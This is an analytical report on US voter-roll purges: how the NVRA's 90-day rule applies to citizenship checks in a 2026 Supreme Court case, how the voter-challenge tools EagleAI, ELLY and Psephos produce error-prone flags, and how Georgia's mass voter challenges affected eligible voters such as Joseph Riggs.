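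Another problem with the department's reading is that a state cannot know who was never eligible until it has checked. The university knows who its coaches are, but an election office has only a list of flagged registrants, and the citizens on it are proper registrants even under the department's reading. If the 90-day rule does not apply because the program is meant to find noncitizens, those citizens lose the protection Congress provided against mistakes.

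The reading would also affect people other than noncitizens. Someone who registered a month before naturalizing and has been a citizen for ten years was not eligible when they registered, so the 90-day rule would not protect that voter in October. *Bell* concerned residence, after an Ohio election board removed people whom other voters had accused of not living there. If the rule does not protect people who were never eligible, a program to find people who never lived at their registered addresses could also continue until Election Day.

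The department argues that citizenship is a "durable and readily ascertainable" status, easier to check than whether someone has moved. Evidence from existing programs gives this little support. At least 22 percent of SAVE's flags were wrong in the Bipartisan Policy Center's study, compared with at least 8 percent of Wisconsin's 2017 flags for moving. These minimums do not prove that citizenship checks are less accurate, but they also do not suggest that the checks are safe enough to exempt from the 90-day rule.

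### The argument in December 2026

The justices heard the case on December 8, 2026. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked Gilbert Dickey, the Republican National Committee's lawyer, why Arizona needed to make these removals within 90 days of an election rather than, for example, 180 days before (Gooding, 2026, *Amy Coney Barrett, Brett Kavanaugh Press Lawyer on GOP-Backed Voter Roll Purge*). Dickey answered that the federal registration form requires only a sworn statement of citizenship, so people could join the roll during the 90 days without showing proof. The Justice Department had made the same point in its brief, calling checks within the window the only way to stop a late rush of noncitizen registrations.

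Arizona's procedure weakens much of that answer. Before the election of November 3, 2026, the quiet period began on August 5. Voters have 35 days to respond to a notice, so anyone who received one after September 29 could not lose their registration before Election Day. The checks could catch people who registered in August and early September, but a noncitizen who registered in October would still be on the roll on Election Day.

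A state can also check applicants before it registers them, which removes no one from the rolls. In *Arizona v. Inter Tribal Council of Arizona* (2013), the Supreme Court accepted that a state may reject an applicant when information it already holds shows the person is ineligible.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh asked why Congress had included the rule. Dickey said it was partly to protect people who move around Election Day. Kavanaugh then raised the history of removals shortly before elections that had caught eligible citizens and caused confusion. If the rule was meant to prevent that confusion, that purpose applies as well to a search for noncitizens as to a search for people who have moved.

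Reporters disagreed about how the justices were leaning. *Supreme Court could greenlight proof of citizenship requirements* (Knutson, 2026), published by Democracy Docket, reported that three conservative justices whose votes may decide the case seemed to favour proof-of-citizenship requirements but seemed more sceptical of removals before elections. *Key US Supreme Court justices seem sympathetic to GOP arguments* (News From The States, 2026) described the conservative justices as open to siding with the Republican Party in a case that could permit sweeping removals in the final days before elections. Barrett also explored arguments that favoured Arizona's reading, according to Gooding, and justices often test positions that they later adopt. The Court usually decides argued cases by early summer.

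### When is a removal "individualized"?

Federal officials also argue that, whomever the rule covers, these removals are individualized even though a computer produced the list. They reason that the federal government does the bulk screening and sends a state particular names, and the state then investigates and removes people one at a time.

The Justice Department made this argument in the summer of 2026 in its suit for Georgia's unredacted roll, saying that the quiet period "poses no barrier" to Georgia acting in an "individualized fashion" on federal alerts (Rivas, 2026, *In SAVE ruling, Supreme Court signals path to weaken key protection*). In their August video call, DHS officials told Nevada that they had "kind of already completed the systematic part," so the state's remaining work was individualized. The courts that rejected the department's demands for voter files did not rule on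 this theory.

When the Supreme Court restored the new version of SAVE in September, the majority observed that the 90-day rule "limits the potential impact" of its order before the midterms. It also noted that individualized inquiries remain lawful, and it counted the government's inability to make them without SAVE as one reason for granting relief. The majority said it "need not decide" whether a bulk search followed by separate removals qualifies as individualized, and it cited the Arizona case in a footnote.

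Rivas takes the order as a sign that the Court may narrow the meaning of "systematic." The worry has some basis, because the majority treated SAVE as useful for individualized inquiries while describing it as a tool for bulk searches. But the majority also relied on the 90-day rule to show that its order would do limited harm. The rule would limit very little if a state could run its whole roll through SAVE in September and cancel the flagged registrations one by one.

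States will not need the theory to remove noncitizens close to an election if the Court holds in the Arizona case that the 90-day rule does not cover them. If the Court holds that it does, individualized removal will be the main way left to act on federal lists in that period.

The statute offers the theory some support. The rule binds "a State," and DHS is not one. The word "systematically" describes how names are removed, not how officials first came to suspect them. *Arcia* itself allows removals based on individualized information, and solid evidence about one person is no weaker because a database search led to it. Suppose SAVE flags a voter, and a clerk finds that he answered on his original form that he was not a citizen, as some had in Denton County, Texas. It would be strange if the clerk could remove him after a neighbour's tip but not after a SAVE flag.

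Against this, every bulk program ends with individual steps.

| Program | Bulk step | Steps for each voter |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2012 | Detzner's office matched the roll against licence records and planned to use SAVE | Notice by mail |
| Virginia, 2024 | The state matched the daily motor vehicle file against the roll | Registrar's check of the match, notice, 14 days to reply |
| Arizona, 2022 law | Counties check voters against SAVE and other databases each month | Notice, 35 days to supply proof |
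| Nevada, 2026 | DHS matched the public voter file against its own records | Federal review of each name, then any inquiry by the state |

If taking a separate step for each voter were enough to avoid the 90-day rule, Florida and Virginia would have won on this point, and it is hard to think of a program that the rule would still forbid. The neighbouring paragraph of section 8 also counts against the theory, because it describes an approved "program" in which a state uses the Postal Service's change-of-address data to identify people who may have moved, then sends each of them a notice. Congress thus used "program" for a process that starts with federal data and continues one voter at a time. A state that works through a DHS list does the same, so the federal origin of the names probably does not exempt its removals from the rule.

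The purpose of the 90-day rule also supports applying it when a state relies on the match alone. An outdated Social Security entry is just as wrong when a federal agency finds it as when a state does, and the citizen has just as little time to correct it. Federal reviewers may clear some of these voters, but a state that never sees the evidence cannot tell which ones.

The theory is more persuasive when the state makes its own inquiry and finds evidence that would justify removal even without the match. The Denton forms are evidence of this kind, and so would be a voter's written admission that they are not a citizen. An unanswered letter is not, because a failure to reply proves little and Florida had also mailed notices to the people it flagged. Nevada's 185 voter numbers also don't qualify, because DHS sent no evidence with them.

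## Software for filing challenges: IV3, EagleAI and ELLY

Like DHS, private activists send election offices lists of suspect voters, and since about 2022 many have used software made for the purpose. These programs compare voter rolls with records that anyone can buy or look up, such as mail-forwarding requests, property tax files and obituaries, but lack the Social Security and driver's licence numbers that ERIC and SAVE use. Activists have mostly filed the results as mass challenges, but the best-known developer now wants them to give lists to friendly officials instead.

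### IV3 and the postal file

True the Vote, a conservative group that organizes challenges to voters' eligibility, created IV3. By 2024 the program seemed to be running in several states, including California, Georgia, New York and Texas, according to the Brennan Center's *Four New Initiatives Driving Mass Voter Challenges* (2024). IV3 compares a state's voter roll with the NCOA file and flags registrations whose addresses differ from the postal record. Users can also search for particular voters and challenge them on other grounds. True the Vote says IV3 helps users prepare each challenge in the form their state requires.

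True the Vote advises users to submit a challenge whenever the registered address "does not match" the postal record, and tells them not to contact the voter. As a result, nobody asks the voter about the mismatch before the challenge reaches an official. There is a good reason for telling users not to contact voters, since a stranger asking questions at the door can frighten people. Check My Vote, a similar tool used mainly in Michigan, encourages door-to-door visits, which the Brennan Center considers a risk.

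The Brennan Center also links IV3 to a federal judge's description of True the Vote's Georgia challenges as "shoddy" and "rife with error." Those challenges were made in late 2020, and Wired did not describe the app until 2022, so the judge's words probably apply more to the postal matching behind IV3 than to the app itself.

### From EagleAI to ELLY and Psephos

John W. "Rick" Richards Jr., a physician in Columbia County, Georgia, founded the company behind EagleAI (pronounced "Eagle Eye") in July 2022. Cleta Mitchell, a lawyer who supported Donald Trump's efforts to overturn his 2020 defeat, promoted the program to activists in her Election Integrity Network. According to The Current, a Georgia news outlet, Richards built some of its searches on the "algorithms" of Jason Frazier, an activist who had challenged almost 10,000 registrations. Frazier looked for people registered at post office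 boxes and other non-residential addresses, and for names that appeared in more than one place.

EagleAI combined such searches with postal, property, business and death records, and could fill in a state's challenge form after a few clicks. In 2025 the project began to split into two products, according to Campaign Legal Center's *ELLY and Psephos* (2026), which is highly critical of both. ELLY, short for "the elector list," is for counties and volunteers, while Psephos, which Richards's son John runs, is for states. Richards told Georgia's State Election Board that ELLY supplements ERIC and that Psephos could replace it.

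### One voter in ELLY

Richards demonstrated ELLY to the Georgia State Election Board on June 3, 2026, and the board's published transcript (2026) shows how the program handles a single registration.

1. The user picks Georgia, the latest copy of its roll and a type of problem. Richards chose people who seemed to have moved and registered at a new address, a group of about 186,000.
2. ELLY shows one person's records side by side. This voter had been on Georgia's roll for 24 years and Ohio's for 33, with a forwarding request dated February 1. Both states had recorded a vote in the same election.
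3. The user opens the property records. The Georgia address was a house converted into a private mailbox business, where 78 other people were registered, and the tax file listed it as commercial with no bedrooms. The Ohio address was a family house with a homestead exemption, a tax reduction for an owner's main home.
4. ELLY lists the problems it has found, four in this case, including the mailbox address and incomplete data.
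5. The user selects a finding and submits it. The case arrives in the county's inbox with the supporting records and the submitter's name, and county staff decide what to do.

Richards said a review takes 30 seconds to two minutes. The steps in EagleAI were similar, but they produced a challenge form for the activist to file.

The mailbox is the strongest evidence here because it cannot be a home. It justifies a letter asking for the address of the voter, who may live in a house nearby. The link to Ohio is harder to judge. One person could have registered in Ohio, moved to Georgia nine years later and recently gone back, leaving both registrations in place, or the records could belong to two people with the same name. Two votes in one election should make a reviewer doubt the match more, since Crosscheck's apparent double voters were almost always two different people. Richards did not say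 which fields must match before ELLY links two registrations.

He said that the Ohio tax exemption made the voter "automatically removable in Georgia." Section 8 of the NVRA does not allow such an exemption to replace the confirmation notice and the waiting period.

### Whether the software uses AI

ELLY joins records on details such as names and addresses, applies fixed tests, such as whether a building has a commercial tax code, and counts the results. Nothing Richards showed the board requires artificial intelligence. A machine-learning program would derive its own matching rules from examples that people had marked as right or wrong.

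Richards has made conflicting statements about whether EagleAI used AI, according to the Brennan Center. The technology news site 404 Media called EagleAI "AI-powered" in *Inside the Plan to Use AI to Purge Voter Rolls*, but described only a program that compiles databases. Patrick Byrne, a businessman who promotes claims that the 2020 election was stolen, has said that ELLY uses AI to clean up voter rolls. In June, Richards said he had asked the chatbot Claude what it would cost Georgia to sign data agreements with the 24 states outside ERIC. He used the answer, $9.6 million in the first year, in his case for ELLY.

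Fixed rules have the advantage that a clerk can see why the program flagged someone, but nobody has published how often each rule is right. Psephos appears to fill this gap by sorting its matches into four tiers, from "high-confidence" matches that require immediate action down to leads for counties to look into. In March 2026 John Richards told the Georgia State Election Board that the tiers work like confidence intervals, according to the board's *Minutes State Election Board Meeting* (2026).

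A confidence tier is a label, unlike a confidence interval, which is calculated from a sample. Measuring a tier's accuracy requires checking a sample of its matches and counting the correct ones, and the minutes record no such check. Psephos's high-confidence matches include records from two states that share a full name and date of birth. Crosscheck used almost the same rule and produced many false matches among people with common names.

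### Why public records mislead

ELLY found something to review in 2.8 million of Georgia's eight million registrations, or 35 percent. These are some of the reasons.

| Reason for the flag | Georgia registrations | How an eligible voter can be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete legal name | About 1.5 million | Gave an initial instead of a middle name |
| Forwarding request from the registered address | 657,385 | Away for a time, or shares a name with someone who moved |
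| Vote recorded before the registration date | 441,000 | The file may give the date of the latest change |
| Missing apartment number | 196,000 | Lives in the building, but the record leaves out the unit |
| Commercial property | 73,000 | Lives in an apartment block or care home |
| Tax-exempt property | 57,000 | Lives in a university dormitory |

Most of these tests find untidy records, which are weak evidence that a voter is ineligible. Even if one in ten people on Georgia's roll were ineligible, a very high rate, and ELLY flagged all 800,000 of them, only about 29 percent of the 2.8 million registrations it flagged would belong to ineligible voters. In South Carolina, Richards said, every registration had something to review. He correctly added that this did not make them all invalid, but flagging every name does not help a clerk choose where to look.

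Property codes are an unreliable guide to whether people live at an address because tax assessors assign them for taxation. An apartment building can be coded as commercial because it is a business for its owner. Ann Dover, the elections director of Cherokee County, Georgia, found that ELLY listed apartments and housing for older people as commercial, mobile home parks as agricultural and some homes as "night clubs / cocktail lounges." Some voters do live in nonresidential buildings. Activists using EagleAI challenged a veteran who had registered at his barber shop while he was homeless.

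Apartment numbers often appear to be missing because of formatting. In 2023 Richards told officials in Columbia County that he had found 197,851 hash signs in the apartment field of Georgia's roll. "Well, they won't match," he said. A program can remove a hash sign before comparing two addresses, so a mismatch caused by one is not evidence of where the voter lives.

ELLY searches for deaths in a purchased collection of obituaries going back to 1998. An obituary may give only a name, an age and a town, and it usually lists surviving relatives, so a search by name can turn up someone who is alive. Richards argues that obituaries are needed because the federal death file has become incomplete, and he cited a 2025 analysis that found it captured only 16 percent of deaths. But Georgia also uses death records from its own health department, which EagleAI did not have.

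Voting histories have gaps because a state deletes a voter's history along with the registration. They also contain votes credited by mistake, as Philadelphia's did. At the meeting where it heard about Psephos, the board considered a man whom state records showed voting in both Georgia and North Carolina in 2024. Fulton County had found that he left its polling place without voting and that staff had credited him with a vote by mistake.

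All these problems are worse without full birth dates. Georgia's public roll leaves out the month and day of birth, according to a letter that the Brennan Center (2023) and other groups sent to Columbia County. In the Crosscheck example, about 11 of the 200,000 possible pairs of Maria Garcias would share a full birth date by chance, but about 4,000 (200,000 ÷ 50) would share a birth year. An address or a forwarding request can rule out many of those pairs.

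Richards told the board that out of 1,000 problems ELLY could find 990 without Social Security numbers, and that ERIC could handle the other ten. Even if that is right, it measures how many problems ELLY misses, not how many of its flags are wrong, and better identifiers would mainly improve the latter. He had been more cautious about EagleAI, saying in a video call that access to birth dates and an official list of felons would make it "so much more effective."

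### What users and officials found

Some of the first complaints came from activists. In 2024, NBC News reported in *Conservative activists find errors in software they hoped would root out voter fraud* that some conservatives had found problems after months of testing such programs. One EagleAI user complained that the program had wrongly flagged her as having moved.

Georgia's secretary of state's office rejected EagleAI in 2023, before any county had tried it. Spokesman Mike Hassinger told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the software offered "zero additional value" because the state already had better data on deaths and duplicate registrations. He also disputed EagleAI's claim that some counties had more voters than residents, because the count included inactive voters who were already being removed from the roll. Richards replied in 2026 that the unreliable data had come from the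 state itself. His reply is fair on typing errors, but it does not explain why EagleAI counted inactive voters.

Two later checks support Hassinger's main point. In 2024 the head of the Republican Party in Bibb County, Georgia, used an EagleAI spreadsheet to challenge 585 people as registered in two places. The county board found that at least 551, or 94 percent, were already inactive. That spring a Florida official found that 95 percent of the names an EagleAI user had flagged in his county were already off the roll or in the process of removal. Most of the people flagged in the two counties probably had moved, but the election offices already knew.

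The Bibb County challenger also listed 159 Mercer University students because they shared an address, which is the same for every building on the campus. He had not made the spreadsheet himself and would not name the person who gave it to him.

Dover's 2026 review of ELLY is the most detailed by an election official. Besides the misclassified homes, she found a county board member's living wife on the obituary list and a suggestion that her own husband had voted twice. She told the state board that ELLY's voting history was "consistently incorrect" and worried that "overzealous people" would report voters because of bad data. Dover looked for mistakes and did not draw a random sample, so her findings give no overall error rate, but they show that someone who knows the county can easily find errors in ELLY.

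North Carolina's election officials were more open to ELLY. One of them, LiVecchi, told the local news site Cardinal & Pine (2026) that it "remains to be seen" whether the program would make the rolls more accurate. LiVecchi also said officials had found some duplicate registrations with other tools an activist had recommended.

### Officials who used the lists

Columbia County came close to adopting EagleAI. In December 2023 its election board approved a one-year licence for $2,000, which it could cancel without penalty if the data proved unreliable. Earlier that year Georgia had banned counties from accepting private gifts or services for running elections.

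In a letter released by the Georgia State Election Board (2024), Campaign Legal Center and American Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that the price was a token fee meant to get around the ban. They cited an email in which Richards said he had planned to charge the county $1 a year. Richards never signed the contract. The county's elections director, Nancy Gay, told 404 Media that her office never used EagleAI and had run out of time to train on it before the 2024 election.

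Gay had wanted to use EagleAI to research mass challenges, which could contain thousands of names. But many of these challenges came from EagleAI or similar searches, so the county could have ended up using the tool to check its own flags. Marisa Pyle of the advocacy group All Voting is Local compared this to a snake eating its own tail.

Checking a challenge against the same record the challenger used adds no new evidence. If an activist challenges a voter because a property file lists her building as commercial, a clerk who opens that file will see "commercial" whether she lives there or not. An independent record, such as her driver's licence or her reply to a letter, could give a different answer. Larry Wiggins, a Democrat on the county board, argued that the software could also confirm that a voter was legitimate, but it could do so only where it held a record that the challenger had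 not used.

Florida's elections director, Maria Matthews, went further in May 2024 without any contract. An activist, Dan Heim, emailed her a list of about 10,000 voters who he believed had moved, based on EagleAI. She forwarded it to county officials and told them to act on it as they "deem appropriate and helpful," although she did not know when he had compiled it or from what sources. The Brennan Center's *Florida’s Use of Unreliable Tool Could Wrongly Remove Numerous Voters from Rolls* (2024) points out that Florida law requires a challenger to sign a sworn statement about each voter, with penalties for lying. Emailing the list bypassed that requirement.

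In Waterford Township, Michigan, an activist used Check My Vote to challenge more than 1,000 people's registrations, and the township removed them from the rolls. The secretary of state's office had the clerk reinstate them because the activist had not filed a separate affidavit for each voter, as state law requires.

After the June demonstration, Janice Johnston, then vice chair of Georgia's State Election Board, proposed linking to ELLY on the board's website. The proposal failed by three votes to two after the chairman, John Fervier, objected to endorsing a product before hearing from its critics, according to the board's *Official Minutes* (2026). Johnston also wanted a pilot project in five to ten counties, according to Democracy Docket's *Georgia election board hears pitch from anti-voting activist on dodgy voter fraud tool* (2026). A pilot could have measured ELLY's precision if the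 counties had determined the status of every voter in a random sample of those it flagged.

The board's investigators used ELLY anyway. That same month one of them, Larry Duckworth, sent Chatham County spreadsheets of about 220 registrations that ELLY had flagged and he considered "questionable." The county wrote to the voters and planned to decide in early August whether to remove those who had not replied, according to a letter to the county from Campaign Legal Center (2026). Frazier, whose searches had helped shape EagleAI, was also an investigator for the board by then, and he presented ELLY to county officials in July.

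Campaign Legal Center argued that state law gives this work to the secretary of state, not the board, and that counties could not accept the use of ELLY as a gift. Richards had told the board that ELLY, like a Google search, has no market value because nobody pays for it. The comparison is weak because Richards buys the data himself and had agreed on a price of $2,000 for EagleAI, which did much the same work.

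### Replacing challenges with informal lists

Richards promotes ELLY as a response to the shortages of time, money, staff and technology that county officials described to him. ELLY is free, and he offers to train volunteers to do the first round of research. It gathers sources that clerks already consult one by one, and he says it "makes no decisions." Anyone can look up their own registration and see what the records show. He also argues that ERIC covers only about half of the country's registrations, while ELLY has 233 million. His son presents Psephos as neutral and offers it to states that have left ERIC or never joined.

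The point about coverage has some merit because ERIC can compare only its members' rolls. ELLY has wider coverage but weaker identifiers, so it finds more possible matches and is less reliable at identifying the real ones. The offer of help also creates work. At two minutes each, 2.8 million cases would take about 93,000 hours before any county employee looked at one. Richards told the board that volunteers could clean Georgia's rolls in roughly 60 days.

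He wants volunteers to send most cases to counties instead of filing challenges. In a March 2026 presentation, he said activists would no longer need to challenge voters in places with "friendlies," meaning sympathetic officials. They could bring "some coffee and donuts" and about 50 cases, then offer the officials access to ELLY on a second visit. Activists would file formal challenges with offices that "fail to react to the data." In June, he told the state board that ELLY would "do away with challenges" because a county could give a challenger a login and receive the cases directly.

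This would spare counties some long hearings, and a county takes little risk if it uses a case only as a reason to write to the voter. ELLY also records who submitted each case, so a county can stop accepting cases from a careless volunteer. But a hearing lets the voter answer the evidence in public. When someone gives the clerk a list instead, nobody has to tell the voters that they are on it, and in a state like Florida the person who submitted it has made no sworn statement.

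The informal route is riskier because Richards thinks counties can cancel some of these registrations at once. He told the board that if a registration had a problem when the office accepted it, it was void from the start, so the 90-day rule would not apply. He counts an incomplete name as such a problem, and said that offices should cancel people registered at a post office "today," though he also recommended sending voters a postcard. Section 8 exempts corrections to registration records, such as adding a missing middle name, from the 90-day rule, but cancelling the voter's registration is a removal.

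## Mass challenges in Georgia

Activists in Georgia have mostly filed formal challenges, although Richards wants them to give lists to friendly officials. Private citizens challenged more than 185,000 registrations nationwide in 2024, nearly half of them in Georgia, according to a Brennan Center count cited in *Georgia election board promotes new voter-roll tool ahead of midterms* (Groves, 2026). Georgia law lets one voter challenge any number of others and requires county boards to rule on every challenge. The boards have rejected the great majority, but some eligible voters have lost their registrations, and courts have only partly settled what federal law allows a board to do with a list of challenged voters.

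### How a challenge works

Georgia has two procedures for challenging a voter's eligibility, known by their section numbers in the state election code. Under both, the challenger must be a voter in the same county as the person they challenge.

A section 229 challenge disputes the voter's registration itself. The county board writes to the voter and must hold a hearing within roughly a month of the filing. The challenger must prove that the voter does not qualify. If the board upholds the challenge, it cancels the registration at once. Either side can appeal to the county's superior court.

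A section 230 challenge disputes a voter's right to cast a ballot. The board must "immediately" decide whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think the challenger is right. This is a much lower standard than proof. If the board finds probable cause, it gives the voter "challenged" status. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Memorandum of Decision* (2024) notes that this does not remove anyone from the roll. But the voter may have to produce evidence at the polls or cast a provisional ballot, and the board then decides, before certifying the results, whether to count that ballot.

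Someone whose registration the board has cancelled can also cast a provisional ballot. According to CBS News, it counts only if the voter proves their eligibility to the county within three days.

The challenger does not have to know the voters or do the research. David Sumrall, the Republican chairman in Bibb County, only had to sign the EagleAI spreadsheet someone had sent him.

### What SB 202 and SB 189 changed

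Before 2021, Georgia law already allowed "any elector" to challenge another and set no limit on the number of challenges. Senate Bill 202, which the Republican-controlled legislature passed that year, explicitly stated that there was no limit. It also set deadlines for the boards and allowed the State Election Board to sanction those that failed to comply. The changes took up a few sentences of a 98-page bill, and voting-rights groups at first paid more attention to its limits on absentee voting. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Georgia later told ProPublica that the changes were "the sleeper element of SB 202."

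Senate Bill 189, signed on May 6, 2024, dealt mainly with evidence. It lists facts that amount to probable cause:

- the voter has died;
- the voter has voted or registered in another jurisdiction;
- the voter has claimed a homestead exemption in another jurisdiction;
- government records show that the voter's registered address is not residential.

An entry in the National Change of Address (NCOA) file is not enough to support a challenge without other evidence that the voter has moved away. The law also bars boards from hearing new challenges in the 45 days before an election. Homeless voters without a permanent address must use the county registrar's office as their mailing address for election purposes, so they have to go there to find out whether someone has challenged them.

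The rule on postal data protects voters because it excludes the evidence behind the largest challenges of 2020 and 2022. The list of grounds, however, makes voters easier to challenge. Someone who moved from Ohio to Georgia and never cancelled the Ohio registration has "registered in another jurisdiction," but that doesn't show where he lives now. The grounds also closely match the searches that EagleAI and ELLY run, including their search for nonresidential addresses.

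Georgia's cut-off comes later than the federal one. Before the election of November 5, 2024, the federal quiet period began on August 7, and Georgia's ban on new hearings began on September 21. In the six weeks between, state law required the boards to rule on challenges, including requests for immediate removal, while the NVRA barred them from removing voters systematically.

Groves reported in January 2026 that most of SB 202 had survived in court, though other suits were pending, including one that disputes the constitutionality of the amended section 230. People who want shorter rolls have also had trouble in federal court. In May 2026 the Eleventh Circuit held that two Georgia voters could not sue over the upkeep of the rolls merely because of their "shaken confidence" in elections, according to *11th Circ. Says Voter Suit Can't Rest On 'Shaken Confidence'* (Riggall, 2026). It is much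 easier for such voters to bring a challenge before the county board.

### How many challenges succeeded

In the table, "upheld" means that a board either removed the voter or put the voter in challenged status.

| Episode | Registrations challenged | Upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True the Vote's list, January 2021 runoffs | About 364,000 | None | 0% |
| 30 counties, first two years or so after SB 202 | About 100,000 | About 11,100 | 11% |
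| Forsyth County, 2022 (included above) | About 32,600 | About 1,100 | 3% |
| Gwinnett County, VoterGA list, 2022 | 37,000 | No removals | 0% |
| Bibb County, May 2024 | 792 | None | 0% |
| 45 counties, from July 2024 until shortly before the election | More than 63,000 | Fewer than 800 | About 1% |

True the Vote announced its challenges in December 2020, weeks before two runoffs that would decide control of the U.S. Senate. Its lawyer conceded in 2025 that none had succeeded, according to Courthouse News' *11th Circuit looks for voter intimidation in 2020 election challenges by conservatives* (2025). About 4,000 voters faced challenges in Muscogee County alone. ACLU of Georgia's *Eligibility of 364,000 Georgia Voters Challenged Before Senate Runoff* describes one man who still lived there but whose son, with the same name, had moved to New York.

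Some of these voters had trouble voting even though nobody had proved them ineligible. Scott Berson, a Muscogee voter, was studying across the state line at Auburn University and had changed his mailing address. Poll workers pulled him out of line for a provisional ballot and would not accept his Georgia driver's licence as proof, although it showed his registered address. He spent several hours finding other documents. Jocelyn Heredia, who had filed a change of address when she rented a flat near Atlanta for work, queued twice in Banks County and voted with a poll worker standing next to her. When she testified at trial in 2023, she had not voted again.

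ProPublica obtained records of every challenge logged after SB 202 in 30 of Georgia's 159 counties, including the 20 largest. Six activists filed about 89,000 of the 100,000 challenges, and another 12 people filed most of the rest. Boards removed at least 2,350 voters and put at least 8,700 in challenged status. Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, accounted for about 1,700 of the removals, mostly in the first half of 2022. Its board then hired a lawyer with more experience in the field and began putting voters in challenged status instead of removing them, leaving their cases until after the election.

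Frank Schneider, a retired finance executive, filed most of the Forsyth County challenges. He began with 13 names in March 2022, sent 507 in April, and by October was sending nearly 15,800 at a time, for a total of more than 31,500. Two other people added about 1,100. The board approved a little over 200 immediate removals and about 900 changes to challenged status. These totals include the other two filers' challenges, so accounts that compare the 200 removals with Schneider's 31,500 challenges alone are slightly off.

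The board dismissed about 28,500 of Schneider's challenges together because they came from matching the roll with the NCOA file, which a federal court had ruled out. It looked at the remaining 4,100 or so individually and upheld about 1,100 of them, or 27 percent, compared with an overall rate of 3 percent.

In Gwinnett County, three people working with the activist group VoterGA delivered eight boxes of affidavits challenging 37,000 voters. County staff spent hundreds of hours reviewing the names and removed nobody, according to the Brennan Center (2023). Gwinnett had more challenges overall than any other county ProPublica examined, and its board dismissed nearly all of them for lack of evidence.

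Sumrall's list in Bibb County included 159 Mercer University students, 585 supposed double registrations, and 48 people registered at post office boxes or parcel shops. The board rejected all the challenges. It noted that homeless people and people escaping domestic abuse need post office boxes, according to Blankenship's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024).

SB 189 did not raise the success rate of challenges in its first months. *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed*, an Associated Press article with figures for 45 counties, found that most of the few successful challenges were in Forsyth County. Gwinnett, Fulton, Cobb and DeKalb counties rejected more than 45,000 challenges and removed fewer than 50 people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

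The week after the November 2026 midterms, Max Clavijo, a Republican member of Forsyth's election board and of the Election Integrity Network, challenged dozens of ballots with data from ELLY, a new use of the software. He told officials that four of the voters were dead. Clark, Blau and Harris (2026) showed in *A Tool Built by Election Deniers Said These Voters Were Dead* that all four were alive, one of them aged 24. The board, which had been the most willing in the state to uphold challenges, rejected his.

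### What a ruling shows about the voter

Boards rule on whether a challenger has produced enough evidence, so the share of challenges they uphold does not measure precision. A rejected challenge may well concern someone who has moved away. Bibb County's board dismissed 585 challenges largely because the state had already made the voters inactive, and Forsyth County's dismissed 28,500 because of the matching method. Neither board found that the challenged voters lived where they were registered.

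An upheld challenge is also weak evidence that a voter was ineligible, because the voter is usually absent. CBS News attended a Forsyth hearing at which none of the 236 challenged voters appeared, and the board cancelled 135 of the registrations. Some of those people had surely moved, but others may not have opened the letter or been able to leave work. The board heard only one side, so it could not tell the two groups apart from the hearing alone.

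The meaning of challenged status also varies. In October 2026 the ACLU of Georgia (2026) reviewed 7,642 Fulton County voters with that status and found that the county had marked more than 7,000 of them because their addresses appeared to be nonresidential, apparently according to tax and zoning records. In a random sample of 1,100 of the addresses, hundreds were houses, apartments or mixed-use buildings. The county replied that the classification would not stop any eligible resident from voting. If so, the status was almost no evidence of whether a voter was eligible, and counting those voters as successful challenges would be a mistake.

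### Joseph Riggs

Joseph Riggs, a longtime resident of Forsyth County, became homeless in 2018 after struggling with depression. He began using a post office box as his permanent address, and he voted in the 2020 presidential election. ProPublica reconstructed what happened next from interviews, recordings and county records.

Riggs was one of the 13 people on Schneider's first spreadsheet, which listed voters registered at post office boxes. Georgia expects people to register where they live, so his record did have a defect. That spring the county sent him a two-page letter asking him to attend a hearing at nine o'clock on a workday in June or send in paperwork to justify, change or cancel his registration.

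He was living in a tent in the woods, within walking distance of his part-time jobs at a McDonald's, a Dollar Tree and a gas station. Attending would have meant an expensive Uber ride and unpaid time off. He did not remember seeing that he could reply by mail. A state election official had also called to question him about his registration, which reminded him of news reports about people arrested for voting illegally. He did not contest the challenge.

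The board heard 11 of the 13 cases, upheld five challenges and dismissed six. Two of the voters it kept on the rolls were engineers who travelled the country for work and used the post office box because they had no permanent home. They had returned a form explaining this. Riggs had no permanent home either, but the board had no form from him.

Joel Natt, the board's Republican vice chair, first moved to remove Riggs and two others together. Anita Tucker, a Democratic member, asked whether this violated the NVRA and proposed sending them a confirmation notice instead, which would have kept them on the roll for about four years. The board's lawyer, Karen Pachuta, said there was no clear case law and advised the members to consider each person separately. Natt then moved to remove them one at a time, and the majority outvoted Tucker.

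Riggs said that "when you're homeless, your vote is the only voice you've got," but he concluded from the letter and the phone call that he no longer had a valid address. A homeless voter in Georgia could register using the closest description of the place where he sheltered, such as a street corner, and give a post office box for mail, but nobody told Riggs this. He did not register again in time and missed the November 2022 election, including a closely fought Senate race he had wanted to vote in.

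The board removed Barbara Helm at the same hearing. She had not seen her letter and learned of her removal in October, after registration had closed. Local Democratic officials took up her case, and she cast a provisional ballot that the board later agreed to count. So at least two of the five challenges the board upheld were against eligible voters. Natt later called the removals "a mistake" and said the board had received little guidance from the state. If the board had marked both voters as challenged, as Fulton County had begun to do, they would have stayed on the roll and could have fixed the defect by providing a new address.

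### Why a private challenge can break federal law

The NVRA restricts states and their local offices, so a private citizen does not violate it by filing a list of voters to challenge. But only a county board can cancel a registration, and section 8 makes no exception for removals that a private citizen requests. If the challenger alleges a move, the board must still get the voter's written confirmation or complete the notice and waiting period, and a section 229 removal skips both. Removing a voter who has died does not conflict with section 8.

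The 90-day quiet period before the 2022 general election began on August 10, so the missing notice was a stronger objection to the June hearing than the 90-day rule. The board also removed voters at a September meeting, within the quiet period, and the ACLU of Georgia urged it to reverse those decisions.

The fullest ruling on the point comes from North Carolina. In 2016, a few private citizens challenged thousands of voters in Cumberland, Moore and Beaufort counties, mostly by producing mail that the post office had returned as undeliverable. State law treated the returned mail as evidence that the voters had moved, and the county boards cancelled many of the registrations. The state branch of the NAACP sued. Four days before the November election, Judge Loretta Biggs ordered officials to restore the voters, and in 2018 she ruled for the NAACP. She found that the counties had removed people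 for a change of residence without the federal notice and waiting period. She also found that the counties had removed voters systematically during the quiet period, even though private citizens had picked the names and the boards had held hearings, because the same kind of mail served as the evidence against everyone and nobody had looked into each voter's circumstances.

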